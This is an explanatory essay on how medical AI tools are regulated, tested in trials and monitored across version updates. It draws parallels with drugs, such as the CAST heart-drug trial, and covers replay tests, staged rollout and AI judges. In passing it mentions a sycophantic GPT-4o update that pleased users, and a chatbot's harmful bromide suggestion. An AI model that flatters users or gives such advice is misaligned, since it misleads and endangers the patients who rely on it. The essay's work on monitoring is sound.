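*How long does biomedical research take?* notes that two other groups also arrived at 17 years but measured different parts of the process. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* and found few that could be compared. A more recent study followed five practices in cancer prevention and screening. The delays averaged 15 years, ranging from 13 for advising patients to quit smoking to 21 for mammography, according to *So what?*, an article on how research changes practice.

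Medicine changes at different speeds. Some changes take more than a decade, but keyhole surgery went from a conference video to 80% of gallbladder operations in about four years. Patients wanted smaller scars, and surgeons who didn't offer the operation could lose business. Nobody had a similar commercial reason to spend months under supervision first. Clinicians may likewise adopt AI tools that save them time much faster than they adopt the precautions for using them.

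### What professional bodies have issued on AI

By late 2026 professional bodies had issued many principles on AI but few binding rules. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions on its own. Under its October framework, AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). In November it added that AI cannot hold a physician's licence (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). It had also decided in 2025 to write model learning objectives on AI for medical students and to give practising doctors more training.

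State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. Their national federation, the FSMB, issued non-binding guidance on AI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced a group to draft recommendations on AI that performs clinical work with little or no supervision by a doctor (FSMB, 2026). Utah's AI office has already gone ahead with a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, even though the state's medical licensing board had called for its suspension, according to a letter from Public Citizen and other groups that oppose such systems.

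Hospitals have more detailed advice. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to tell patients when AI directly affects their care, to monitor tools according to their risk, and to arrange for vendors to notify them of updates that may call for an extra check. It also advises them to treat events such as a major decline in performance after an update as safety incidents and, where appropriate, to share them with an outside organisation without naming patients.

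The Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Certified hospitals must keep some form of register of their AI products and track changes to them, a commission executive told Healthcare Dive. Certification is voluntary and covers how the hospital manages AI. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it does not cover the tools themselves.

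Practice is less consistent. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals, conducted before most had language-model assistants. About 65% used predictive models, such as software that estimates which patients will deteriorate. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that many clinicians don't know what their employer's AI policy is.

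### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Most of this guidance depends on clinicians catching the tool's mistakes, but experiments suggest that they miss many of them. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
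|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Explaining an AI model's predictions may not stop clinicians from being misled by them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. The difference between those two falls could be due to chance.

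Both experiments used artificial cases. Clinicians may take more care with real patients, or they may take less because they are busier in practice and the tool is usually right.

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

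The fall is worrying because these doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the patients were not randomised, and those examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention, a problem they might correct more quickly.

Loss of skill would weaken the safeguard that the College of Surgeons wanted in 1990. Surgeons who could perform the open operation could switch to it when the keyhole one went wrong. But a doctor who can no longer find adenomas without an AI tool can't safely switch it off if it starts to fail after an update.

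### Certifying AI like a doctor

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard to oversee generative AI roughly as society oversees doctors. A model would pass medical exams, work under expert supervision as a trainee does, and then face regular reassessment. Either the FDA or a new national board could grant and withdraw certification. Patel's employer sells such models, but the argument is somewhat persuasive because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every question it might receive, just as medical exams don't test doctors on every patient they might meet.

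Supervised practice could be quick for an AI model. A doctor trains for years partly because patients arrive one at a time, but a model can answer 10,000 stored or live cases in a few days. If a supervisor needs five minutes to check each answer, ten doctors could finish in about two working weeks. If they found no harmful answers, the rule of three would exclude harms more common than about 1 in 3,300. That holds only if the supervisors recognise every harmful answer, which Dratsch's study of radiologists shows is unlikely when they see the model's answer before forming their own.

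The strongest objection is that a vendor can replace an AI model overnight after it is certified, whereas a doctor who passes an exam this year will still have most of the same knowledge next year. Doctors do decline, and in about half of the 62 studies in a 2005 review led by Niteesh Choudhry, those with more years in practice did worse on every measure. But the decline is usually gradual, so reassessing doctors every few years has a reasonable chance of catching it.

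Unlike a doctor, a model could retake its exams after every update. But passing an exam is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. In 2023 an update barely changed GPT-4's score on medical licensing questions but left it no better than chance at identifying prime numbers. The medical score alone would have given an examiner little warning of that decline.

A model state law shows how licensing could go wrong. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, proposes that states license companies to provide care through AI, in some cases without human supervision. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if its service performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get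 the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch, so a company using one of its models would have to replace it at least once during those two years. The state could then grant a full licence based partly on the record of a model that is no longer used to treat patients.

Certification would make more sense if an update triggered a new review. Hospitals already watch new doctors closely for a limited period, then review their results at regular intervals. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google employees including Patel, compares monitoring of AI to these reviews. It adds that people change how they question a model as they get used to it, so its performance can shift even when the model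 stays the same. After each update, a hospital could return the tool to close supervision, as it would a surgeon learning a new operation.

### Norms that survive an update

Some habits that clinicians form around an AI tool depend on the particular version, and others don't.

| Norm | After an update |
|---|---|
| Record when AI contributed to care, and which version | Still applies |
| Check outputs that could cause serious harm | Still applies |
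| Tell patients when AI affects their care | Still applies, though the risks to mention may change |
| Stay able to do the task without the tool | Still applies |
| Know where this model tends to err | May be out of date |
| Skim the kinds of output that have been reliable | Unsafe until someone retests them |

The norm of checking high-risk outputs still applies when the model changes, because the risk comes mostly from how the output is used in medicine. A tenfold error in an insulin dose is dangerous whichever model makes it. The norm also has to be selective. Chevon Rariy, a doctor who advises the FDA on digital health, told Craven that it is unrealistic to expect tired clinicians to audit every output. A hospital could require a full check of drug doses and let doctors read draft appointment letters more quickly.

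The practice of informing patients also carries over to AI tools, but it protects patients less than it may seem to. In 1990, a patient could ask how many keyhole operations a surgeon had done, but Gibbs and Auerbach still concluded that patients generally can't judge a surgeon's competence by themselves. Patients are even less likely to know what to ask about an AI model's version.

Knowing where a model errs is the most useful of these habits day to day, but an update can make that knowledge harmful. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people learned when to trust an AI's recommendations, then received a more accurate version that made different mistakes. People and the AI together could do worse after the update, because people kept trusting the AI in situations where it had become unreliable. Similarly, a radiologist who has learned over a year that a tool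 never misses large brain bleeds could still rely on it to catch them the day after an update that causes it to miss some.

Some of this knowledge will still be correct, since models from different companies share certain weaknesses, such as failing to apply updated guidelines fully. But doctors can't tell which parts are still correct unless someone checks. Staff at a complication conference could record the version, the question and the wrong answer for each AI error they discuss. When the vendor replaces the model, they could ask the new version the same questions and tell their colleagues which warnings still apply.

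## Randomised trials and the harms that experience missed

Professional habits can pass on knowledge of a harm only if someone has noticed it. Doctors have used some treatments for years, convinced that they were helping, while the treatments injured or killed patients. A long record of use is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Many of these treatments were shown to be harmful by randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who receives the treatment, then compare those patients with the ones who don't.

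### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing that this would save lives. The FDA had approved the drugs because they suppressed the beats, without evidence that patients lived longer. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021), drawing on an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman, reports that the agency and drug companies agreed on this standard for approval at a conference whose leader had industry support. Several FDA members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit.

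The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether patients lived longer on the drugs. According to CHI Health, an American hospital group, some prominent cardiologists thought giving such patients a placebo would be malpractice. The researchers first tried the drugs on everyone and randomised only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, about three-quarters of the total. These patients should have been the most likely to be saved by the drugs. The table shows the deaths over an average of ten months.

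| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

If the drugs had made no difference, a gap this large in deaths from irregular heartbeats would have arisen by chance about four times in 10,000. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 and went on testing a third, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

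Encainide and flecainide caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. That is at least 80 times the rate of carbamazepine's skin reaction in mainly white populations, yet doctors recognised that carbamazepine caused the reaction and missed that the heart drugs caused deaths. Epilepsy doesn't explain a blistering rash, so doctors had reason to suspect the drug, whereas a damaged heart can explain a sudden death. A doctor with 20 such heart patients would have lost one or two of them in ten months on the drugs, and probably one or none without them.

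Doctors don't send in a Yellow Card about a death that seems to have an obvious cause. The patient's family would have struggled to sue, because the doctor had followed the standard of care. Senior doctors taught junior ones to treat the extra beats, and each new heart tracing seemed to confirm that the treatment was working. When regulators have withdrawn dangerous medicines, they have usually relied on case reports, but here doctors had hardly anything to describe in one.

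Comparing patients on the drugs with older published death rates might not have helped either. According to *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991), 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, which was low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors, so the death rate on the drugs could have looked fairly normal beside those older figures. Randomisation solves this problem because, apart from chance differences, it balances the groups on age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody has measured. The placebo group then shows what would have happened to the treated patients without the drugs.

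There had been warnings before CAST. In a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a related drug, nine of the 49 treated patients died, compared with one on placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how the investigators put this down to chance and did not publish the trial until 1993. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 review of existing trials found no evidence that drugs of this type reduced deaths. It also cites an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of Americans a year at the peak of their use. This estimate is hard to check, but at CAST's rates, 20,000 extra deaths a year would require about 350,000 patients like those in the trial to be taking the drugs all year.

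Doctors still prescribe flecainide for other heart rhythm problems. In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) accept CAST's result but argue that doctors have applied it too broadly, to patients whose heart disease is quite different from that of the patients in the trial. Their evidence is mostly observational, so it has the weakness that CAST exposed.

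### Counselling that got the credit for natural recovery

Psychological debriefing was popular in the 1980s and 1990s. Within hours or days of an accident, assault or disaster, survivors had a single session with a counsellor to talk about what had happened and how they felt. The aim was to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and survivors received the session whether or not they had symptoms. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* notes that people may still expect debriefing because the method is plausible.

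Researchers in Oxford randomised 106 people who were in hospital after road accidents to a one-hour debriefing or to none. Four months later, debriefing had made no difference. In *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims*, Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) found that after three years the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms and were more anxious about travelling than the others. Among the patients who had been most distressed at first, only those who had not been debriefed had recovered. But only 61 of the 106 took part in the three-year follow-up, according to NEJM Clinician, and the missing patients could have changed the result.

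Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed 15 trials in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* and found that a single session of debriefing did not prevent the disorder. In one trial, people who had received debriefing had about 2.5 times the odds of PTSD a year later compared with those who had not. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop, and most guidelines now advise against routine single sessions for adults. The evidence of harm is much less consistent than in CAST. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* reports that, of 11 trials in an earlier version of the review, six found no difference and two found harm. The trials that followed people longest were more likely to find harm.

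Counsellors had good reason to believe in debriefing, since most people they saw got better. Suppose 30 of every 100 accident survivors have severe symptoms in the first week, and 20 of the 30 recover within a year without help. If debriefing slows recovery so that only 15 recover, the counsellor still sees the number with severe symptoms fall from 30 to 15. Debriefing seems to have cured half of them, but it left five people ill who would otherwise have recovered.

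Researchers can make the same mistake. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, an analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, found large improvements in studies that only compared people before and after the session. It set those studies aside because natural recovery could explain the improvements. Studies with a control group showed no consistent benefit, though four favoured debriefing and one found it harmful.

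### How often trials overturn standard practice

A *medical reversal* occurs when a trial finds an established practice no better than doing less or than what doctors did before. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) examined ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* for reversals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered leading cancer journals.

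| Journals searched | Studies of an established practice | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, 2003–2017, and *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

Prasad and colleagues also counted 138 studies that confirmed the established practice, almost as many as the reversals. Some of the reversals may not last. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of the 396 practices. The reviews supported 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive about 109. They found no review for the other 78.

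These percentages don't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers seldom run trials of practices that nobody doubts. Nobody randomises people with type 1 diabetes to go without insulin, for example. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 established practices, of which 100 don't work, and that researchers test 60 of those 100, because they already look doubtful, but only 90 of the 900 that work. Then 60 of the 150 trials, or 40%, will overturn a practice, even though only 10% of all the practices don't work. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results, which would raise the percentage further.

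Untested practices may also be unsound. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of recommendations in American cardiology guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence. Nobody knows what share of the other recommendations would hold up in a trial.

A reversal also doesn't always mean that the treatment was seriously harmful. Doctors used to put thigh-length compression stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, the stockings did little to prevent clots, which occurred in 10.0% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events such as skin damage occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without.

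### Harms that psychotherapy trials don't record

In a trial, researchers can find only the harms they look for. In 2014 Ulf Jonsson and colleagues examined 132 randomised trials of psychological treatments. Only 28 contained any sign that the researchers had monitored harm to individual patients, and only four described both adverse events and the method used to record them. Drug trials, by contrast, routinely record adverse events.

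Some patients report harm when asked. Mike Crawford led a survey of more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, and about 5% said it had had lasting bad effects. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of them would have felt just as bad without treatment.

Psychotherapy is a poor benchmark for the safety of AI chatbots. Although people have practised it for over a century, the harms of many types of therapy are not as well documented as those of the drug carbamazepine. A chatbot whose developer records every worrying conversation could look more dangerous than a human therapist simply because nobody is counting the therapist's mistakes.

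### What trials of AI devices have measured

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used the FDA's summaries of the devices to look for registered trials, then looked for results on the trial registry and in medical journals. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial and found posted results for 12. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was patients' health, such as deaths, serious illness or ability to function.

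For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Like the number of extra heartbeats, accuracy is useful to know but doesn't show whether patients do better. Software that finds more suspicious spots on a scan helps patients only if treating those spots lengthens or improves their lives, and some spots would never have caused any trouble.

The true number of tested devices is probably higher than three. The search could have missed trials that the FDA's summaries didn't mention, and companies may have unpublished results. Other counts differ because they measure different things. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that 22 of 521 devices had been through a randomised trial of some kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't examine devices without AI, so they can't tell whether AI devices are any worse. Some devices hardly need such a trial. Software that sharpens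 an image can do harm, but few people would wait for a study of deaths before using it.

They propose a trial of at least 2,000 patients for each device after clearance. That would be enough to detect a harm as large as the one CAST found. If 3% of patients normally die, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.5% would require about 40,000 patients in total.

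### Three trials of language models

Most research on medical language models has used exam questions. A review cited in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* found that only 5% of studies used real patient data. Randomised trials with real users are now appearing, but the three below were too small or too short to detect rare harms.

In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on fine-tuned versions of the Falcon and Llama 2 models. They randomised 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Without a control group, the whole 6.1-point fall would have looked like the chatbot's effect.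 Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. Most psychotherapy trials record less about such problems, but this trial tested the chatbot only under staff supervision.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever that person would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than the control group at either task. They often left out important details, and didn't always pick the right answer from the ones a model suggested. Nobody in the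 study was ill, so it couldn't measure injuries caused by these mistakes.

A third trial, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Paul Lukac and colleagues randomised 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX, its rival Nabla, or neither, for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while the 1.7% saving with DAX could have been due to chance. The doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. The researchers named the products but not the versions they tested.

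### When the version changes before the trial ends

Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Bean's results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, the month OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening took much longer. Researchers began enrolling its roughly 106,000 women in April 2021 and published the main result in January 2026. Women whose scans were read with AI had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 for the usual method, so the AI was no worse. The trial tested version 1.7 of the software, and its maker had released version 2 by the time the result was published. Enrolling more women would not have shortened the trial much, because the cancers took up to two years to appear.

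A trial of an older AI model is still useful if the cause of its result also applies to the newer model. For example, people may leave out important symptoms whichever model they talk to. A newer model might ask better questions, but only another trial would show whether those questions are enough to solve the problem.

Researchers could test a class of tools instead of a single version. Bean's team did this on a small scale with models from three companies. The results were similar, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o. This approach assumes that the tools share whatever produces the result. That was reasonable for the heart drugs, since all three proved dangerous, but it is less safe for the note-writing tools, where a trial of Nabla alone might have led hospitals to expect the same saving from DAX.

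Another option is a *platform trial*, which keeps running while treatments enter and leave it. One example is Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments, which began in March 2020. By June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives and that hydroxychloroquine didn't, and it went on to test other drugs. An AI platform trial could add each new version of a tool as it came out and drop the old one. It would have to compare patients treated with each version to patients treated without the tool over the same weeks, because patients and medical practice also change over time.

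The design also depends on vendors announcing their updates and on each version being used with enough patients. A hospital that could use a tool on 200 patients a day would have 18,000 patients in the 90 days before the next update. With half of them in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a complication from 3% to 3.75%, provided that the complication appeared within days. For rarer complications, researchers would need more hospitals or results from earlier versions. Using earlier results brings back the problem of how much each old version should count, but a platform trial would at least supply the data to estimate it.

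Developers could also randomise the rollout of each update, since they often release new versions gradually anyway. If they chose the first users or hospitals by lot, the others would serve as a comparison group until they received the update. Shadow deployment can't replace this comparison, because the output of a tool running in shadow mode doesn't reach patients.

Chatbots have enough users for a randomised trial to detect even a small rise in a common condition. Suppose an update increases heart attacks from 100 to 101 per 10,000 users. A randomised rollout would need about 16 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No drug trial could be that large, but more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Randomisation would also remove the bias that comes from chatbot users being younger than other people.

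But the developer would have to keep the two groups on different versions until the heart attacks had happened, and would need a way to count them. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to everyone in two days, and a developer can't normally tell from a chat log that the user later went to hospital. Linking accounts to medical records would require users' consent. Any differences between those who agreed and those who refused would not bias the comparison between versions if the developer randomised only people who had already agreed, but the result might not apply to everyone else.

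A randomised rollout compares the new version only with the old one, so it will find no difference if both are equally harmful. Small increases in harm can also add up over successive updates. Suppose a hospital's complication rate starts at 3%, and it accepts any update that raises the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. After ten updates, the rate could be 5% even though every update had passed. At one update every 90 days, this would take about two and a half years. A hospital group could detect such harm by keeping a few randomly chosen clinics without the tool, as long as their doctors could still do the work unaided.

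## Testing each version and monitoring it in use

The developer of an AI tool can test a new version on cases that the old one has already handled, which comes close to showing how past patients would have fared with it. A drug company can't test a new pill this way. The developer can then run the new version in the background at a hospital, release it to a few users, and withdraw it within hours if something goes wrong. These steps take days or weeks, but each finds only some kinds of failure.

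### Replaying old cases

A *regression test* runs a new version on stored cases to see whether it fails where the old one succeeded. The cases may come from patients' records, exam questions, or known failures such as ChatGPT's bromide suggestion. Each case needs a right answer, or a list of what a safe answer must and must not contain.

Suppose a hospital replays 10,000 cases. The old version fails 40 times and so does the new one, so both have a failure rate of 0.4% and the average score doesn't change. Matching the results case by case shows how much did change:

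| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 9,930 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 10 |

The new version fails on 30 cases that the old one handled. Staff who had learned all 40 of the old version's failures would be watching for 30 that no longer happen, and wouldn't know about the 30 new ones.

Matching the results in this way is called a *paired comparison*, and it can also detect a decline that the totals leave in doubt. Suppose the new version fails on the same 40 cases as before and 15 others, for a total of 55. Two unrelated totals of this size typically differ by about 10 through chance alone, so a gap of 15 is weak evidence of a decline. The paired results are much stronger evidence, because 15 cases got worse and none got better. If changes were equally likely in both directions, all 15 would go the same way only about once in 16,000 times.

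McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired results, compares only the number of cases that got worse with the number that got better. In the first example both numbers are 30, so the test correctly shows no difference in the failure rate. But the update might have fixed 30 clumsy letters and introduced 30 wrong drug doses, so a hospital also needs a list of the 30 new failures and some measure of how serious they are.

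Some of the 30 new failures may not be due to the update, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The hospital can check by running the old version twice. If the second run fails on ten cases that the first got right, about ten of the 30 are probably due to chance.

A computer that handles 100 cases at once, at ten seconds each, would replay all 10,000 in 17 minutes, but a clinician who spent five minutes marking each answer would need over 800 hours. If the answers have a fixed form, such as a diagnosis code, staff need to mark only those that changed. In 2023 an update changed 12.2% of GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions, and at that rate the marking would take about 100 hours. Free-text answers are harder to mark because almost all of them will have new wording, and someone must decide which differences matter.

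Stored cases cover only failures that someone has seen or thought of. They also become less useful once a developer trains a model on them. A model trained on the bromide question will pass it but might still recommend some other toxic salt. Testers therefore need to hide some cases from the developer and keep adding new ones.

### Running the new version in the background

In a *shadow deployment*, a tool runs on live cases but its output doesn't affect care. This tests it on current patients, with the hospital's own equipment and records, which can differ from the stored cases in unexpected ways.

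Jethro Kwong, Lauren Erdman and colleagues described an example from Toronto in 2022. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which babies with a swollen kidney had a blockage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the shadow test. The babies' ages, the proportion with a blockage on each side and the format of the images had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

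A short shadow test can reveal a collapse like this but not a rare harm. At 200 uses a day, a two-week test covers 2,800 cases. If it finds no harm, the rule of three excludes only harms more common than about 1 in 930. The test also can't show how people respond to the tool, such as whether a radiologist would accept its mistakes or ignore its correct warnings. The new version of a chatbot can write a reply to each message in the background, but the patient sees only the current version's replies, so the test can't show how a whole conversation with the new version would go.

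### Releasing it to a few users first

The developer can then release the new version to a small share of its users, such as 1%. Suppose the version harms 1 in 10,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day, and people report one harm in 1,000. As before, about 3,000 people would be harmed before there was a 95% chance of at least one report. A full release would harm that many people in 18 hours, and a 1% release in 75 days.

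The smaller release therefore harms as many people as a full release before the first report, but fewer afterward. If the company takes three more days to investigate and withdraw the version, a full release harms another 12,000 people and a 1% release another 120.

A developer learns much more from a small release if it looks for problems itself, by reading a sample of the first users' conversations or asking those users what happened. It also has to choose the users well, because enthusiasts who volunteer to try a new version may not be the people that version puts at risk. Some failures also please users, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o.

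Withdrawing a version can take hours, though OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o for everyone. A hospital can restore an old version only if it has kept that version's instructions and documents and its vendor still offers the old model. A patient who has stopped a drug on the tool's advice won't know that the tool has since changed.

### When to raise the alarm

After release, a hospital can check a sample of the tool's answers every day. But if it tests each day whether errors are significantly above normal, at the usual 5% level, it has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days even if the error rate hasn't changed. *Sequential tests* solve this problem by adding up the evidence as it arrives.

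Factories have used one such test, the cumulative sum chart, since the 1950s. In 2003 the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that a similar method, applied to death certificates, could have raised an alarm about the English family doctor Harold Shipman in the mid-1980s. Police arrested Shipman in 1998, and an inquiry found that he had murdered 215 patients.

Suppose a hospital accepts errors in 1% of answers and wants to know if the rate doubles to 2%. It keeps a running score:

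- Each wrong answer adds 0.69, which is ln(0.02/0.01).
- Each right answer subtracts 0.01, because ln(0.98/0.99) is about −0.01.
- The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 5.

The two numbers are the logarithms of how much more likely each result is at an error rate of 2% than at 1%. About 70 right answers cancel out one wrong answer, so the effect of an isolated error fades, but eight errors in quick succession trigger the alarm. The table gives approximate averages.

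| Error rate after the update | Answers checked before an alarm | Time at 50 checks a day | Time at 10 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a false alarm) | 60,000 | 3 years | 16 years |
| 2% | 1,100 | 22 days | 110 days |
| 5% | 210 | 4 days | 21 days |
| 10% | 90 | 2 days | 9 days |

A hospital that makes ten checks a day would not notice a doubling of errors before a 90-day version was replaced. Five hospitals that use the same version could pool their checks and notice it in 22 days. They could also lower the alarm threshold, but then they would have more false alarms to investigate.

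### Clinicians and AI judges

Random checks are good for estimating how often a tool makes common errors, but they find few rare ones. Suppose a version gives 18,000 answers in 90 days, 18 of them dangerous, and clinicians check a random 5%, or 900. On average they will see about one of the 18. If an AI model picks 900 suspicious answers for them to check, and those include 80% of the dangerous ones, they will see about 14. The hospital should still check some answers at random, because otherwise it can't discover which dangerous answers the model misses.

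An *AI judge* is a model that rates another model's answers. On OpenAI's HealthBench test, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' decisions about whether an answer met each criterion with an F1 score of 0.71, about as well as physicians matched each other. Emma Croxford and colleagues (2025) tested judges on AI summaries of patients' records. The best judge scored 0.82 out of 1 for agreement with clinicians' ratings and took 22 seconds per summary. These results are good enough for tracking average quality, but they don't show what share of rare, dangerous errors a judge would catch.

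The judge also changes. If the old judge detects 80% of a tool's errors and the new one detects 90%, the error count will rise by an eighth even if the tool is the same. A hospital can avoid being misled by keeping the same judge when it updates the tool. When the judge has to change, the hospital can run both judges on a set of answers that clinicians have already marked.

Mistakes that the judge and the tool share are harder to deal with. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using another company's model as the judge therefore helps less than one might hope. Models from different companies tend not to apply updated guidelines fully, so a judge might approve outdated advice because it would have given the same advice. Giving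 the judge a clinician's checklist for each type of question should help, but only with the errors the clinician thought to list.

### Monitoring a skill instead of a task

Hospitals may use one model for dozens of tasks, each with too few cases for anyone to spot a rare failure. In 2025 Katherine Kellogg and colleagues proposed *capability-based monitoring*, which means grouping tasks by the skill they share, such as summarising, reasoning or translating, and looking for failures across each group.

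Suppose a hospital uses a model to write 40 kinds of summary, 50 of each per day. After an update, the model drops the word "no" from "no chest pain" in 1 summary in 1,000. The staff responsible for any one kind of summary would see this error every 20 days on average, and might take it for an isolated mistake. Someone monitoring all 2,000 daily summaries would see it about twice a day.

Pooling can also hide a failure. If errors double from 1% to 2% in only one of the 40 tasks, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.025%. A hospital would also need to monitor its riskiest tasks separately. Kellogg and colleagues proposed a way of organising the work but did not test whether it finds more failures in practice.

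### What developers see in conversations

Developers can search far more conversations than any hospital can. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated the same percentage for signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania.

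OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these figures a great deal. For example, if 560,000 users have signs of psychosis or mania and the detector also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the estimate rises by about 800,000, to more than double the true number.

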